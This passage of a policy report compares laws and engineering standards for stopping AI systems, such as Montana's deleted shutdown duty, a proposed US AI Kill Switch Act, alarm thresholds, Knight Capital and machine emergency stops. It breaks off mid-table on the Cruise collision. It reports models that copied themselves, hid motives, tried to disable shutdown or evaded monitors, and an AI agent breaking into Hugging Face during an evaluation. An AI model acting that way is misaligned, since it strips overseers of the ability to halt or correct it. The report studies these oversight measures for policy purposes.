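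This division works well for software that the provider hosts. If an online hiring tool mishandles applications, its provider can switch it off for every employer at once. It works less well for a controller in a locked cabinet at a water plant, because the provider may be in another city with no remote access, and someone at the plant has to halt it. Article 12(1) is the best legal basis for requiring the utility to do so. It requires everyone from developer to user to promptly detect and rectify incidents capable of causing harm. A court could reasonably read "rectify" to include stopping the system, but this is not explicit in the law. The utility also has a financial reason to act, since Vietnamese deployers can owe compensation for harm even when they have run a high-risk system properly.

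The technician might also hesitate because the law forbids users of high-risk systems to make "unauthorized interventions" that alter the system's features, and it counts any individual who interacts directly with the AI as a user. Pressing a stop button should not count as altering a feature. Disconnecting a sensor or switching off an automatic function is harder to classify, so a careful deployer would state in its procedures which of these acts its staff may perform.

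Article 7 prohibits anyone from obstructing, disabling or falsifying the mechanisms for human oversight, intervention and control that the law requires. A plant manager who locked the manual mode to stop the night shift from slowing production would break this rule even if the controller never malfunctioned. A supervisor who logged safety checks that nobody had made might break it too. The EU Act has no equally direct prohibition, so an EU authority would have to pursue the same conduct through the deployer's duties to follow the instructions and give its overseers real authority.

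The authorities can also require a suspension, recall or reassessment after an incident, and can order a temporary suspension if they find that a provider has misdescribed a system's level of risk. Systems already running when the law took effect have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. In the meantime, an authority can halt any that it considers likely to cause serious harm. The EU is more lenient and exempts most older systems.

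China has so far relied on voluntary guidance for stop and override controls. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 recommends circuit breakers and "one-click control". A circuit breaker normally cuts a system off when it crosses a preset limit, without a technician having to notice the problem. Authorities cannot enforce the framework against a company that installs neither measure.

### Montana's deleted shutdown duty

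In early 2025, Montana came close to adopting a stop duty for deployers that was, in some respects, more specific than the EU's. The duty was in the original wording of its Right to Compute Act, which mainly limits how far the state may restrict people's use of computers. The amended version of Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) shows that this wording would have required deployers to be able to disable AI control of critical infrastructure and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". Deployers would also have had to consider possible disruption before a full shutdown, have a fallback and a plan for running the facility without the AI, and review and test these arrangements every year.

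Under Montana's original draft, the water utility would have had to switch the controller off once a year and check that the night shift could dose the water by hand. Unlike the EU's Article 26(5), the draft expressly addressed what should replace the system, but it left the deployer to decide whether to stop it.

None of this remains in the enacted section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), which requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one published by the US standards institute NIST. The deployer develops the policy "after deploying the system", with no deadline, so a plant could run for some time without a policy. A plan the deployer has already prepared under federal requirements is enough. A good policy would probably include a way to switch the AI off,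 since professional risk managers would expect it, but a deployer that left it out could argue that it had still considered the framework.

The amendment also narrowed the range of systems covered. The original duty applied to any AI system in control of critical infrastructure, but the amended bill applied only to "critical" AI, meaning a system that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". The bill's definitions did not include that phrase. Legislators elsewhere generally use it for decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to, so it does not fit easily with a machine that sets a chlorine dose.

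A less visible change may matter more in the long run. The Act lets the state restrict computing only where doing so is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as an example of such an interest, but the amended bill replaced that example with having a risk management policy. The list is open-ended, so a future legislature could still defend a shutdown rule, but it could no longer make the easiest argument, that the Act itself lists shutdown as a compelling interest.

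The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, requested the change in the Senate's energy and technology committee, according to the Montana Legislature's copy of the amendment. The bill's opponents did not force it. The amended bill gives no reason for the change. Two plausible reasons are that a mandate to install shutdown controls fit poorly with a law meant to protect computing from government mandates, and that deployers were concerned about cost. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* notes the softer rule for critical AI systems but does not attribute it to either motive. The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists it under a title about "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

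### California's approval before action

California's SB 833 would have required a person to approve every plan or action of an AI system before the system carried it out, instead of letting the system act until someone stopped it. The requirement would have applied to state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, which would also have needed a person to monitor the system in real time. Senator McNerney, who introduced the bill, argued that California had no standard approach to human oversight in these sectors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025).

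Like the EU's two-person rule for biometric matches, the requirement protects well against a system that acts too fast for anyone to interrupt. However, a controller that sets a dose every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day, and a technician who has approved 200 normal doses in a row may not check the next one carefully. Waiting for approval can also be dangerous, because if the water suddenly needs more chlorine and nobody answers the request, the old dose continues.

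Successive versions of the text in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) address part of this problem. An earlier version exempted existing automated systems if human oversight would cause "an immediate pause that would destabilize that system". The later version dropped that exemption but allowed an agency to replace prior approval with periodic checks if its own oversight staff found prior approval "substantially disruptive". Prior approval would substantially disrupt almost any fast controller, so the agencies with the most time-sensitive systems would have had the weakest duty. Periodic checks find bad actions only after the system has carried them out.

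The bill would not have covered private operators, and its definition of a state agency appears to leave out city waterworks. It passed the Senate 37 to 0. Industry groups led by TechNet opposed it, mainly because of its incident reporting section, which would have required reports within four hours for some urgent threats. McNerney agreed to remove that section, which seemed to settle their main objection, but an Assembly committee still held the bill on 13 August 2026, late in the two-year session.

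### The US AI Kill Switch Act

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), addresses the companies behind the most powerful models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover only a company that operates such a system or builds it into one of its own, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A water utility or an employer that only used one of these systems would have no duties under the bill.

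The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days from enactment to issue rules under which these companies must keep the technical ability to:

- stop the model from producing outputs;
- cut off all users, or only the accounts that pose a risk;
- shut the system down entirely.

The department would also have to consider a graduated scheme, in which a company might slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities or move dependent operations to a backup before shutting the model off. The companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days.

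Unlike the Korean guidelines or Montana's original text, the bill has a section on emergencies. If the department determines that a covered incident has occurred, it may order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Others require no harm, such as the system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding a capability from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The trigger is later than the EU's in that the incident must already have happened, but it could still come well before anyone is hurt.

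A company would have to obey an order while contesting it. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. For a company that only just met the revenue threshold, that could equal 4 per cent of its annual revenue from the technology.

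Supporters point out that no law currently guarantees that a company can shut down its own model. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department recently "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. This example helps their case because, if officials will find some way to halt a model they consider dangerous, a law with a defined trigger, a proportionality requirement and a right of appeal may restrain them more than improvisation would.

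Critics doubt that a switch would work when it was most needed. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a fictional rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. Semafor reports that models have already copied themselves, hidden their motives and tried to disable the switch. The bill partly addresses this by making sabotage of a shutdown instruction an incident in itself. However, it does not expressly require companies to rehearse a shutdown, and without a test there is little assurance that the switch would work on a system that might resist it.

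CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the bill's mandate to a government backdoor. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 encryption device with built-in access for law enforcement, and researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year. The comparison is weak for a model that runs on its developer's own servers, because the developer can generally cut off customers already, and officials would send the company an order rather than operate a switch themselves. Attackers might still target the shutdown controls, which would need strong protection.

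The same article is more persuasive about dependence. Banks, power grids and water systems increasingly rely on AI agents, and shutting down one model could interrupt all of them at once. A utility that suspends its own controller can choose a quiet hour and call in extra staff, whereas a federal order would take effect whether or not the utility had a fallback. The bill would require the company to notify its customers as far as practicable, and the department to weigh the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules. Neither provision would ensure that the plant has a trained technician with a test kit when the model is shut down.

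Both supporters and critics have linked the bill to an AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the break-in two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during an internal evaluation of an unreleased OpenAI model, while the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only technology that a company offers to others. The sponsor's text is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure, which may explain the poor fit. OpenAI could find it hard to argue that an agent attacking another company was still inside a controlled test, but the bill might still not cover the model because it was unreleased.

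The bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in early January. Broadband Breakfast also describes a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. According to a November summary from one of its sponsors, the bill would let states keep stricter rules, but the sponsors have not yet published bill text with that change.

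## When the duty to intervene begins

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act sets an early trigger for suspending a system, while the US AI Kill Switch Act would set a later one for government shutdown orders. Decision-makers have incomplete evidence, so no trigger can rule out both false stops and missed stops. But a deployer can estimate which mix of the two errors does the least damage.

### The threshold formula

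A technician at the water plant suspects that the chlorine controller has a dangerous fault. Let *p* be the probability that it does. The choice then depends on three amounts:

- *H*, the harm to expect if a faulty controller runs on;
- *h*, the harm that remains even if the technician stops a faulty controller now, such as illness from water already in the pipes;
- *S*, the cost of the interruption, which the utility pays whether or not the controller was faulty.

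Leaving the controller on has an expected cost of *pH*. Stopping it costs *S* for certain, plus an expected *ph*. Stopping is cheaper when *S* + *ph* < *pH*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *S* / (*H* − *h*)

Suppose a fault would cause €2,000,000 of harm if the controller kept running (H) and €400,000 if a technician stopped it (h), and each stop costs the utility €20,000 (S). The threshold for stopping is S / (H − h), which is 20,000 / 1,600,000, or 1.25 per cent. A technician who puts the chance of a fault at 2 per cent should therefore stop the controller, even though 49 out of 50 such stops will be false alarms on average. Fifty stops would cost the utility €1 million and prevent an average of €1.6 million of harm.

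The threshold depends on the utility's preparations. It rises to 25 per cent if nobody on the night shift can dose by hand and an interruption would cost €400,000, so a utility that trains its staff and rehearses manual dosing can justify stopping on weaker evidence. The threshold also rises if stopping would achieve little. If €1,600,000 of the harm is already unavoidable, the technician needs a 5 per cent suspicion, and if stopping would do as much harm as continuing, no level of suspicion justifies it.

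Weather forecasters have used the same reasoning for decades. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on AI weather forecasting, traces it to work published in 1952. Its rule is to take precautions when the probability of the event exceeds the cost of the precautions divided by the loss they would prevent. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) instead sets the threshold by comparing how bad the two kinds of error are. In its example, community consultation suggests that missing a severe event is about three times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of one in four, or 25 per cent. For the water plant, a missed stop costs €1,580,000 more than a correct one, which is 79 times the cost of a false stop. The threshold is therefore one in 80, or 1.25 per cent, as before.

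Doctors face the same choice when deciding whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains that they may treat suspected malaria even when its probability is low, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn against counting the same uncertainty twice. If a faulty controller harms people only one time in ten, the utility can account for that in H or in p, but not both.

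The formula also needs an accurate probability. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) derives its threshold for a perfectly calibrated forecast, in which events given a 2 per cent chance happen 2 per cent of the time. A controller that reports "98 per cent confidence" in its dose may not be right 98 per cent of the time.

A technician can usually check again in a few minutes, but the formula assumes there is only one chance to decide. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) handles this by repeating the comparison at every decision interval, using the probability that the bridge fails during that interval. For the controller, H should likewise cover only the harm that could occur before the next decision. If five more minutes of dosing could add €100,000 of avoidable harm, the threshold for stopping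 before a quick hand test is 20 per cent rather than 1.25 per cent.

### How much an alarm proves

Most alarms for rare faults are false, even when the alarm is accurate. Suppose the utility's alarm sounds for 95 per cent of faults (its sensitivity) and stays silent in 99 per cent of checks without a fault (its specificity), and there is a fault in one check in 10,000. In a million checks there are 100 faults, and the alarm catches 95 of them. It also sounds in 9,999 of the 999,900 checks without a fault. So 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about 0.9 per cent.

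That is just below the 1.25 per cent threshold, so one alarm alone would justify a hand test but not leaving the plant on manual dosing all night. An alarm is more likely to indicate a real fault when faults are more common. If a software update has raised the fault rate to one check in 1,000, the probability of a fault after a single alarm is almost 9 per cent, and the technician should stop.

A second, independent alarm of the same quality would sound for about 90 of the 95 real faults but only 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so when both sound, the probability of a real fault rises to about 47 per cent. But if both alarms read the same drifting sensor, the second adds no information and the probability stays at 0.9 per cent. If the second alarm repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the probability is about 1.8 per cent. If it repeats more than about 71 per cent of them, the probability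 falls below the threshold.

Buying the second alarm from another company may not make it independent of the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. These figures do not directly predict false alarms at a water plant, but they are a reason not to assume that two AI monitors will fail independently.

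Asking a second person is of limited help, because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used ten collections of past decisions to simulate a procedure in which a second person settles disagreements between a human and an AI without seeing the AI's advice. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time. A chemical test kit is a better second check on the chlorine controller because it uses neither the controller's sensor nor its software.

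### Expected cost and fundamental rights

The formula measures harm and interruption on the same scale, and lawyers dispute whether this is legitimate when fundamental rights are at stake. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, which seems to invite the calculation, but the harms it covers include discrimination and the loss of a fair trial. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) cites several scholars whose work supports the objection that measuring the value of a fundamental right is inherently contradictory.

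Part of the difficulty is that stopping a system and leaving it running harm different people. An employer that suspends a hiring tool pays for the interruption, but applicants suffer if the tool keeps running. If the employer valued the applicants' lost interviews at €60,000 and its own inconvenience at €50,000, it could use the formula to justify running the tool until it was 83 per cent sure of the bias, though few courts would accept that argument.

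Gasiola and colleagues think quantifying risk can be reconciled with protecting rights. They read the Act as a balancing exercise that weighs possible harm against the system's legitimate purpose and considers severity first. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) similarly proposes estimating likelihood and severity, then applying a legal balancing test. But Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for the calculation, and they warn of "risk hacking" if providers and deployers can choose their own. They mainly worry that companies will classify systems as less risky than they are, but a deployer that wants to avoid a suspension also has an incentive to understate risk.

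An employer that refuses to calculate and waits for proof is still applying a very high threshold. A reasonable compromise is to use probabilities to judge how strong the evidence of discrimination is, but to leave the deployer's own savings out of the decision. This also fits Article 26(5) better, since the article does not mention the cost of stopping.

### Oversight as signal detection

Overseers also apply thresholds, usually without stating them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying them with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as finding a tumour on a scan. The theory separates how well someone can tell a faulty output from a sound one, called discrimination here and written *d′*, from how much evidence they need before they report a fault, called the criterion and written *c*. If Z converts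 a percentage into its position on a bell curve, and the hit rate and false-alarm rate are the shares of faulty and sound outputs that the person reports, then:

*d′* = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

The water plant's alarm has a hit rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, so its *d′* is about 4. If the utility lowered the criterion without improving the alarm, it might catch 99 per cent of faults but sound in 5 per cent of normal checks. It would catch four more faults in every hundred, with five times as many false alarms. A law that requires deployers to act on weaker suspicion has the same effect. Reducing both missed faults and false alarms requires better discrimination, which comes from sources such as sensors, records and training.

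An AI tool can shift people's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before saying yes, without anyone noticing. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. They were as accurate overall as people working alone, but they accepted weaker evidence that the theme was present, so they made a different mix of errors. People who knew more about the task were better at telling whether the theme was present, but their criterion shifted just as much. Judging word sets is very different from working in a control room, but the result suggests that a deployer that measures only its overseers' accuracy could miss a change in how readily they intervene.

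People also tend to miss faults when they are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 per cent of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. In a separate field experiment, participants missed fewer cancerous cells when half the images used to give them feedback showed one, even though only 20 per cent of the other images did. A utility could apply this by regularly giving its technicians simulated faults, since they might otherwise work for years without seeing a real one.

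Whether people correct an error can also depend on who they think made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as either a person's or an AI's. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the more than 1,300 teachers in the study were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they believed an AI had given it.

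AI overseers can also reject correct outputs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another assistant's restaurant recommendations, and varied how much detail the models saw about the checks the assistant had supposedly made. The models caught almost every planted error at every level of detail. But as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58 to 96 per cent. The two most advanced models barely changed. A utility that used a susceptible model to trigger stops would have to dose manually on most nights, and a test that only counted missed faults would not reveal the problem.

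An authority could measure both errors by planting known faults among normal outputs and recording what the overseers do. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that such tests take considerable resources, while checklists are simple but may be ineffective.

### Fixed triggers in securities trading

Regulators of automated trading have tried both leaving the decision to judgement and fixing a limit in advance. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, says a single decision should be enough to withdraw every order, though the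 mechanism need not be one button. Article 12 does not specify when a firm must use this function, and cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades.

Other trading rules do fix the trigger in advance:

| Rule | What triggers the stop | Who decides the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU kill functionality for trading firms | An emergency, which the rule does not define | The firm, at the time |
| EU limit on repeated executions | A set number of repetitions by one algorithm | The firm, in advance |
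| US market access rule (15c3-5) | Orders beyond a credit or capital limit, or signs of erroneous or duplicate orders | The firm, in advance |
| EU kill functionality for exchanges | Listed events, such as erroneous duplicate orders | The regulation |
| US market-wide circuit breakers | A fall of 7, 13 or 20 per cent in the S&P 500 share index in a day | The exchanges' rules |

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) lists the events that require an exchange to cancel a member's orders. They include a request from a member whose own systems can no longer delete the orders, which gives the firm a backup if its own stop switch fails.

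A stock exchange's circuit breaker halts trading without anyone having to diagnose the cause. When the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, trading normally pauses for 15 minutes, whether the reason is a software fault or bad economic news. Some of these halts are bound to be unnecessary. Regulators accept them because a pause is short and affects all traders alike, so it does little damage compared with the harm it could prevent.

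### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it did not stop a faulty trading system for about 45 minutes. Knight was already subject to the market access rule. The US securities regulator's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes how the fault arose and how staff responded. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

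In 2003 Knight stopped using trading code called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Two years later Knight moved the function that signaled to the code when an order was complete, without retesting the code. In late July 2012, staff installed new software that reused the switch for activating Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

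At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending e-mails that referred to the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to Knight staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' requests. Senior staff soon saw a large position building in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

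Knight's technology team tried to find the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt, it removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code on those as well. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell.

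A crude automatic limit would have worked far faster. If the unwanted positions grew at an even pace, they grew by almost $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about a second. A limit a hundred times higher would rarely interfere with normal business, and it would have stopped the orders in under a minute and a half. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the system that failed.

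Knight's staff seem to have acted as if they had to find the cause before disconnecting the system. The threshold formula requires only a probability of a serious fault. If disconnecting would have cost $1 million and ten more minutes of trading could have cost $100 million, a 1 per cent probability was enough. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

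Fixed limits can also miss a danger. Knight limited order prices to within 9.5 per cent of the best price in the market. This limit did not catch the faulty orders, partly because it did not cover orders that customers had placed before the market opened. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data, and had responded with safeguards against only that particular mistake.

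The best arrangement for an AI deployer is probably a fixed limit that always stops the system, with overseers free to stop it earlier. Korea's guidelines come closer to this than the AI Act, because they call for developers to design criteria for intervention. Under the AI Act, a utility can set its own limit for the chlorine controller, but staying within that limit would not prove that the utility had no reason to suspend the system earlier.

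### Harms without a moment of emergency

A limit on individual outputs does not help if every output looks acceptable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects or halts single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone examines results over days or weeks. Slight bias in a hiring tool shows up only in systemic oversight, so the deployer has to assign someone to do it.

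Correcting individual cases may still reduce the harm. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored shortlists for gender fairness (higher is fairer). The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Recruiters' review raised this to 0.791, still below the 0.813 they achieved by searching manually. An employer could see its recruiters overriding the tool every day and wrongly conclude that they had removed the bias.

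Aggregate figures take time to become informative. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a tool that selects 30 per cent of female candidates and 40 per cent of male ones, so women's selection rate is 75 per cent of men's. With ten candidates of each sex, the difference is one person, and a tool that treated both sexes equally would select fewer women than men about four times in ten by chance.

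The employer would need about 175 candidates of each sex before a gap of that size met the usual statistical test, which allows a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Even with that many, the test would miss a tool that really had this bias about half the time. If the true rates were 36 and 40 per cent, the employer would need more than 1,100 of each. A small company might never have that many candidates, and a large one could reject many women before it did. The usual test is therefore too demanding to decide when to suspend the tool. If a suspicious gap appears in the first hundred applications, the employer should at least examine the tool, perhaps by submitting matched CVs that differ only in the candidate's sex.

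Frequent testing creates the opposite problem. An employer that applies the same test to a new batch of candidates every month has about a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the tool is fair. To reduce that risk, the employer can require stronger evidence at each check or use a statistical method designed for repeated testing.

Someone also has to decide what counts as unfair. The provider may specify a minimum ratio between the groups' selection rates, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* questions whether that ratio binds the deployer's overseer. The ratio is useful as a fixed trigger, but it should not be decisive, since an employer with other evidence of discrimination could hardly ignore that evidence because the ratio was still acceptable.

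Some harms are invisible to any single deployer. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each company interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If 20 companies had chosen independently and at random, almost everyone would have received an interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants received none. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that training after the initial stage may also make models' biases more alike, particularly on age, and concluded that auditing each model separately is not enough. Only an authority or researcher with data from many employers could detect that the same applicants were being rejected everywhere, so a duty to intervene that depends on what one deployer knows would not be triggered.

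Gradual loss of accuracy is easy to miss because no month looks much worse than the one before. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic model starts at 95 per cent accuracy and loses half a percentage point a month. If the hospital checks 500 cases each month, random variation alone will typically move the result by about one point, twice the monthly decline. A trigger that compares each month with the previous one may never fire, but one set at three points below the original 95 per cent would fire after about six months.

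That works only if the hospital learns the correct diagnoses, and many deployers learn the right answer late or never. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. Until it learns the outcomes, the deployer can watch for changes in the system's input data or in how often staff override it. Such changes are weaker evidence, because they can occur while the model remains accurate.

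Monitoring for slow harms has to compare each affected group's results with a fixed baseline and include the number of cases behind them. The results have to reach a named person on a set date, and that person has to know which result requires a suspension. Without a set date, a deployer can keep waiting for more data.

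## What counts as a safe stop

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a high-risk system be able to halt in a safe state, but the Act does not define that state. A deployer that decides to stop its system still has to know what should happen to the equipment, the process and the people who depend on it after the stop. Engineers worked out much of this for factory machines long ago, and their rules are still the most exact.

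### Emergency stops on machines

The international standard *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850:2015) defines an emergency stop as a function that a person starts with a single action to avert or reduce a hazard. It must work at all times and override the machine's other functions, without impairing protective ones such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire. The stop holds until somebody resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. A worker who has just freed a colleague from a press can therefore release the button without setting the press in motion.

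The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 sets out three ways to stop. Take a robot arm that is swinging a steel plate across a workshop:

- A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. The robot maker Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes this as uncontrolled, because each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the arm brakes along its path, then cuts it.
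- A category 2 stop also brakes the arm under control, but leaves the power on afterwards.

Category 0 relies least on the control system, so it suits cases where that system is at fault. Category 1 stops the machine more gently, but the controller has to work properly for a moment longer. According to the equipment maker Schneider Electric, the manufacturer chooses between them by assessing the risks of the particular machine. Category 2 suits a change of operating mode. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, manufacturers may not use it for emergencies, presumably because a second fault could move an arm that still has power.

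A stop can also create a hazard. If the button cut the current to a magnet holding a workpiece on a spinning table, the workpiece could fly off. ISO therefore notes that magnets and brakes may have to keep operating after the rest of the machine has halted. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the device to stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where machines work together, the stop must also reach any linked equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. A lost network connection must not create a hazard or block a stop command already given, which matters for any machine controlled from a remote server.

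Both sets of rules treat the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, because it works only after a person has noticed the danger and reached the button. If that takes one second, a robot arm moving at two metres a second travels two metres before it starts to brake, and another half metre if it then slows evenly to a stop over half a second. A fence keeps people out of that space without anyone having to react. For machines that learn, the European Union also requires that control systems must not let them act beyond their defined task and movement space. A maximum dose built into a water plant's pump would be a similar limit.

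ISO also requires the designer to ensure that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing the button, so the designer must work them out in advance. The AI Act has no such express requirement. A technician might therefore have to work out during an emergency whether the button stops only the AI controller or the chlorine pump as well, and will probably wait if unsure.

### The minimal risk condition

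Stopping a driverless car in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing may be more dangerous than driving on. The car should instead reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car might need to reach it after a breakdown or a driving software failure, or when a human driver does not respond to a request to take over.

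The word "minimal" in "minimal risk condition" is too strong. In January 2020, Britain's standards body, BSI, defined the condition as one in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records that by June the aim was only to "reduce the risk of a crash". A stop in a live traffic lane could meet the June definition but not the January one.

It is also unclear whether a stop should be judged against the system's own limits. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the state that a driving system can attain, given its own limits, from the state that it should attain, given the rest of the car and the road. Suppose a car's software can brake but cannot change lanes after a camera fails. Stopping in the middle lane is the best it can do, even if the car is mechanically sound and the hard shoulder is empty. If a regulator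 accepts the attainable state, it holds poorly designed systems to a lower standard. The same choice arises under Article 14, and the state the system should attain is the better test there too, since a provider should not be able to call a stop safe just because its product is incapable of a safer one.

The UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules, listed as Regulation 185 in the GlobalAutoRegs registry (2026), use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the rules set out when a car must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the car should come to a full stop with the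 parking brake on, which could be in the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

This flexibility is reasonable, since no list could cover every road, but it makes reporting more important. Two months before the adoption, *ADS* (2026), from the engineering association SAE, pointed out that the text required manufacturers to report a failure to reach the condition, but not a car that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. Manufacturers must still monitor and report how their cars perform on the road, according to UN News (2026), but a bad stop that hurt nobody might be recorded as a success.

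The United States has no equivalent federal rule. Its road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), asked for comments on a related UN draft in January. Nevada (2023) has a definition for one narrow class of driverless vehicle, which must achieve a "reasonably safe state" that "may include" a complete stop. That wording allows for cases in which the vehicle should not stop.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the investigation report for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, with technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise filed the report with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

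A human driver in the next lane hit the woman first, at about 35 km/h, and threw her into the taxi's path. The driver fled. The rest took less than nine seconds:

| Seconds after the taxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi struck her at about 30 km/h, having only just begun to brake |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It came to a stop |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over, dragging her at up to 12 km/h |
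| Under 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connected to its cameras while it was still moving |
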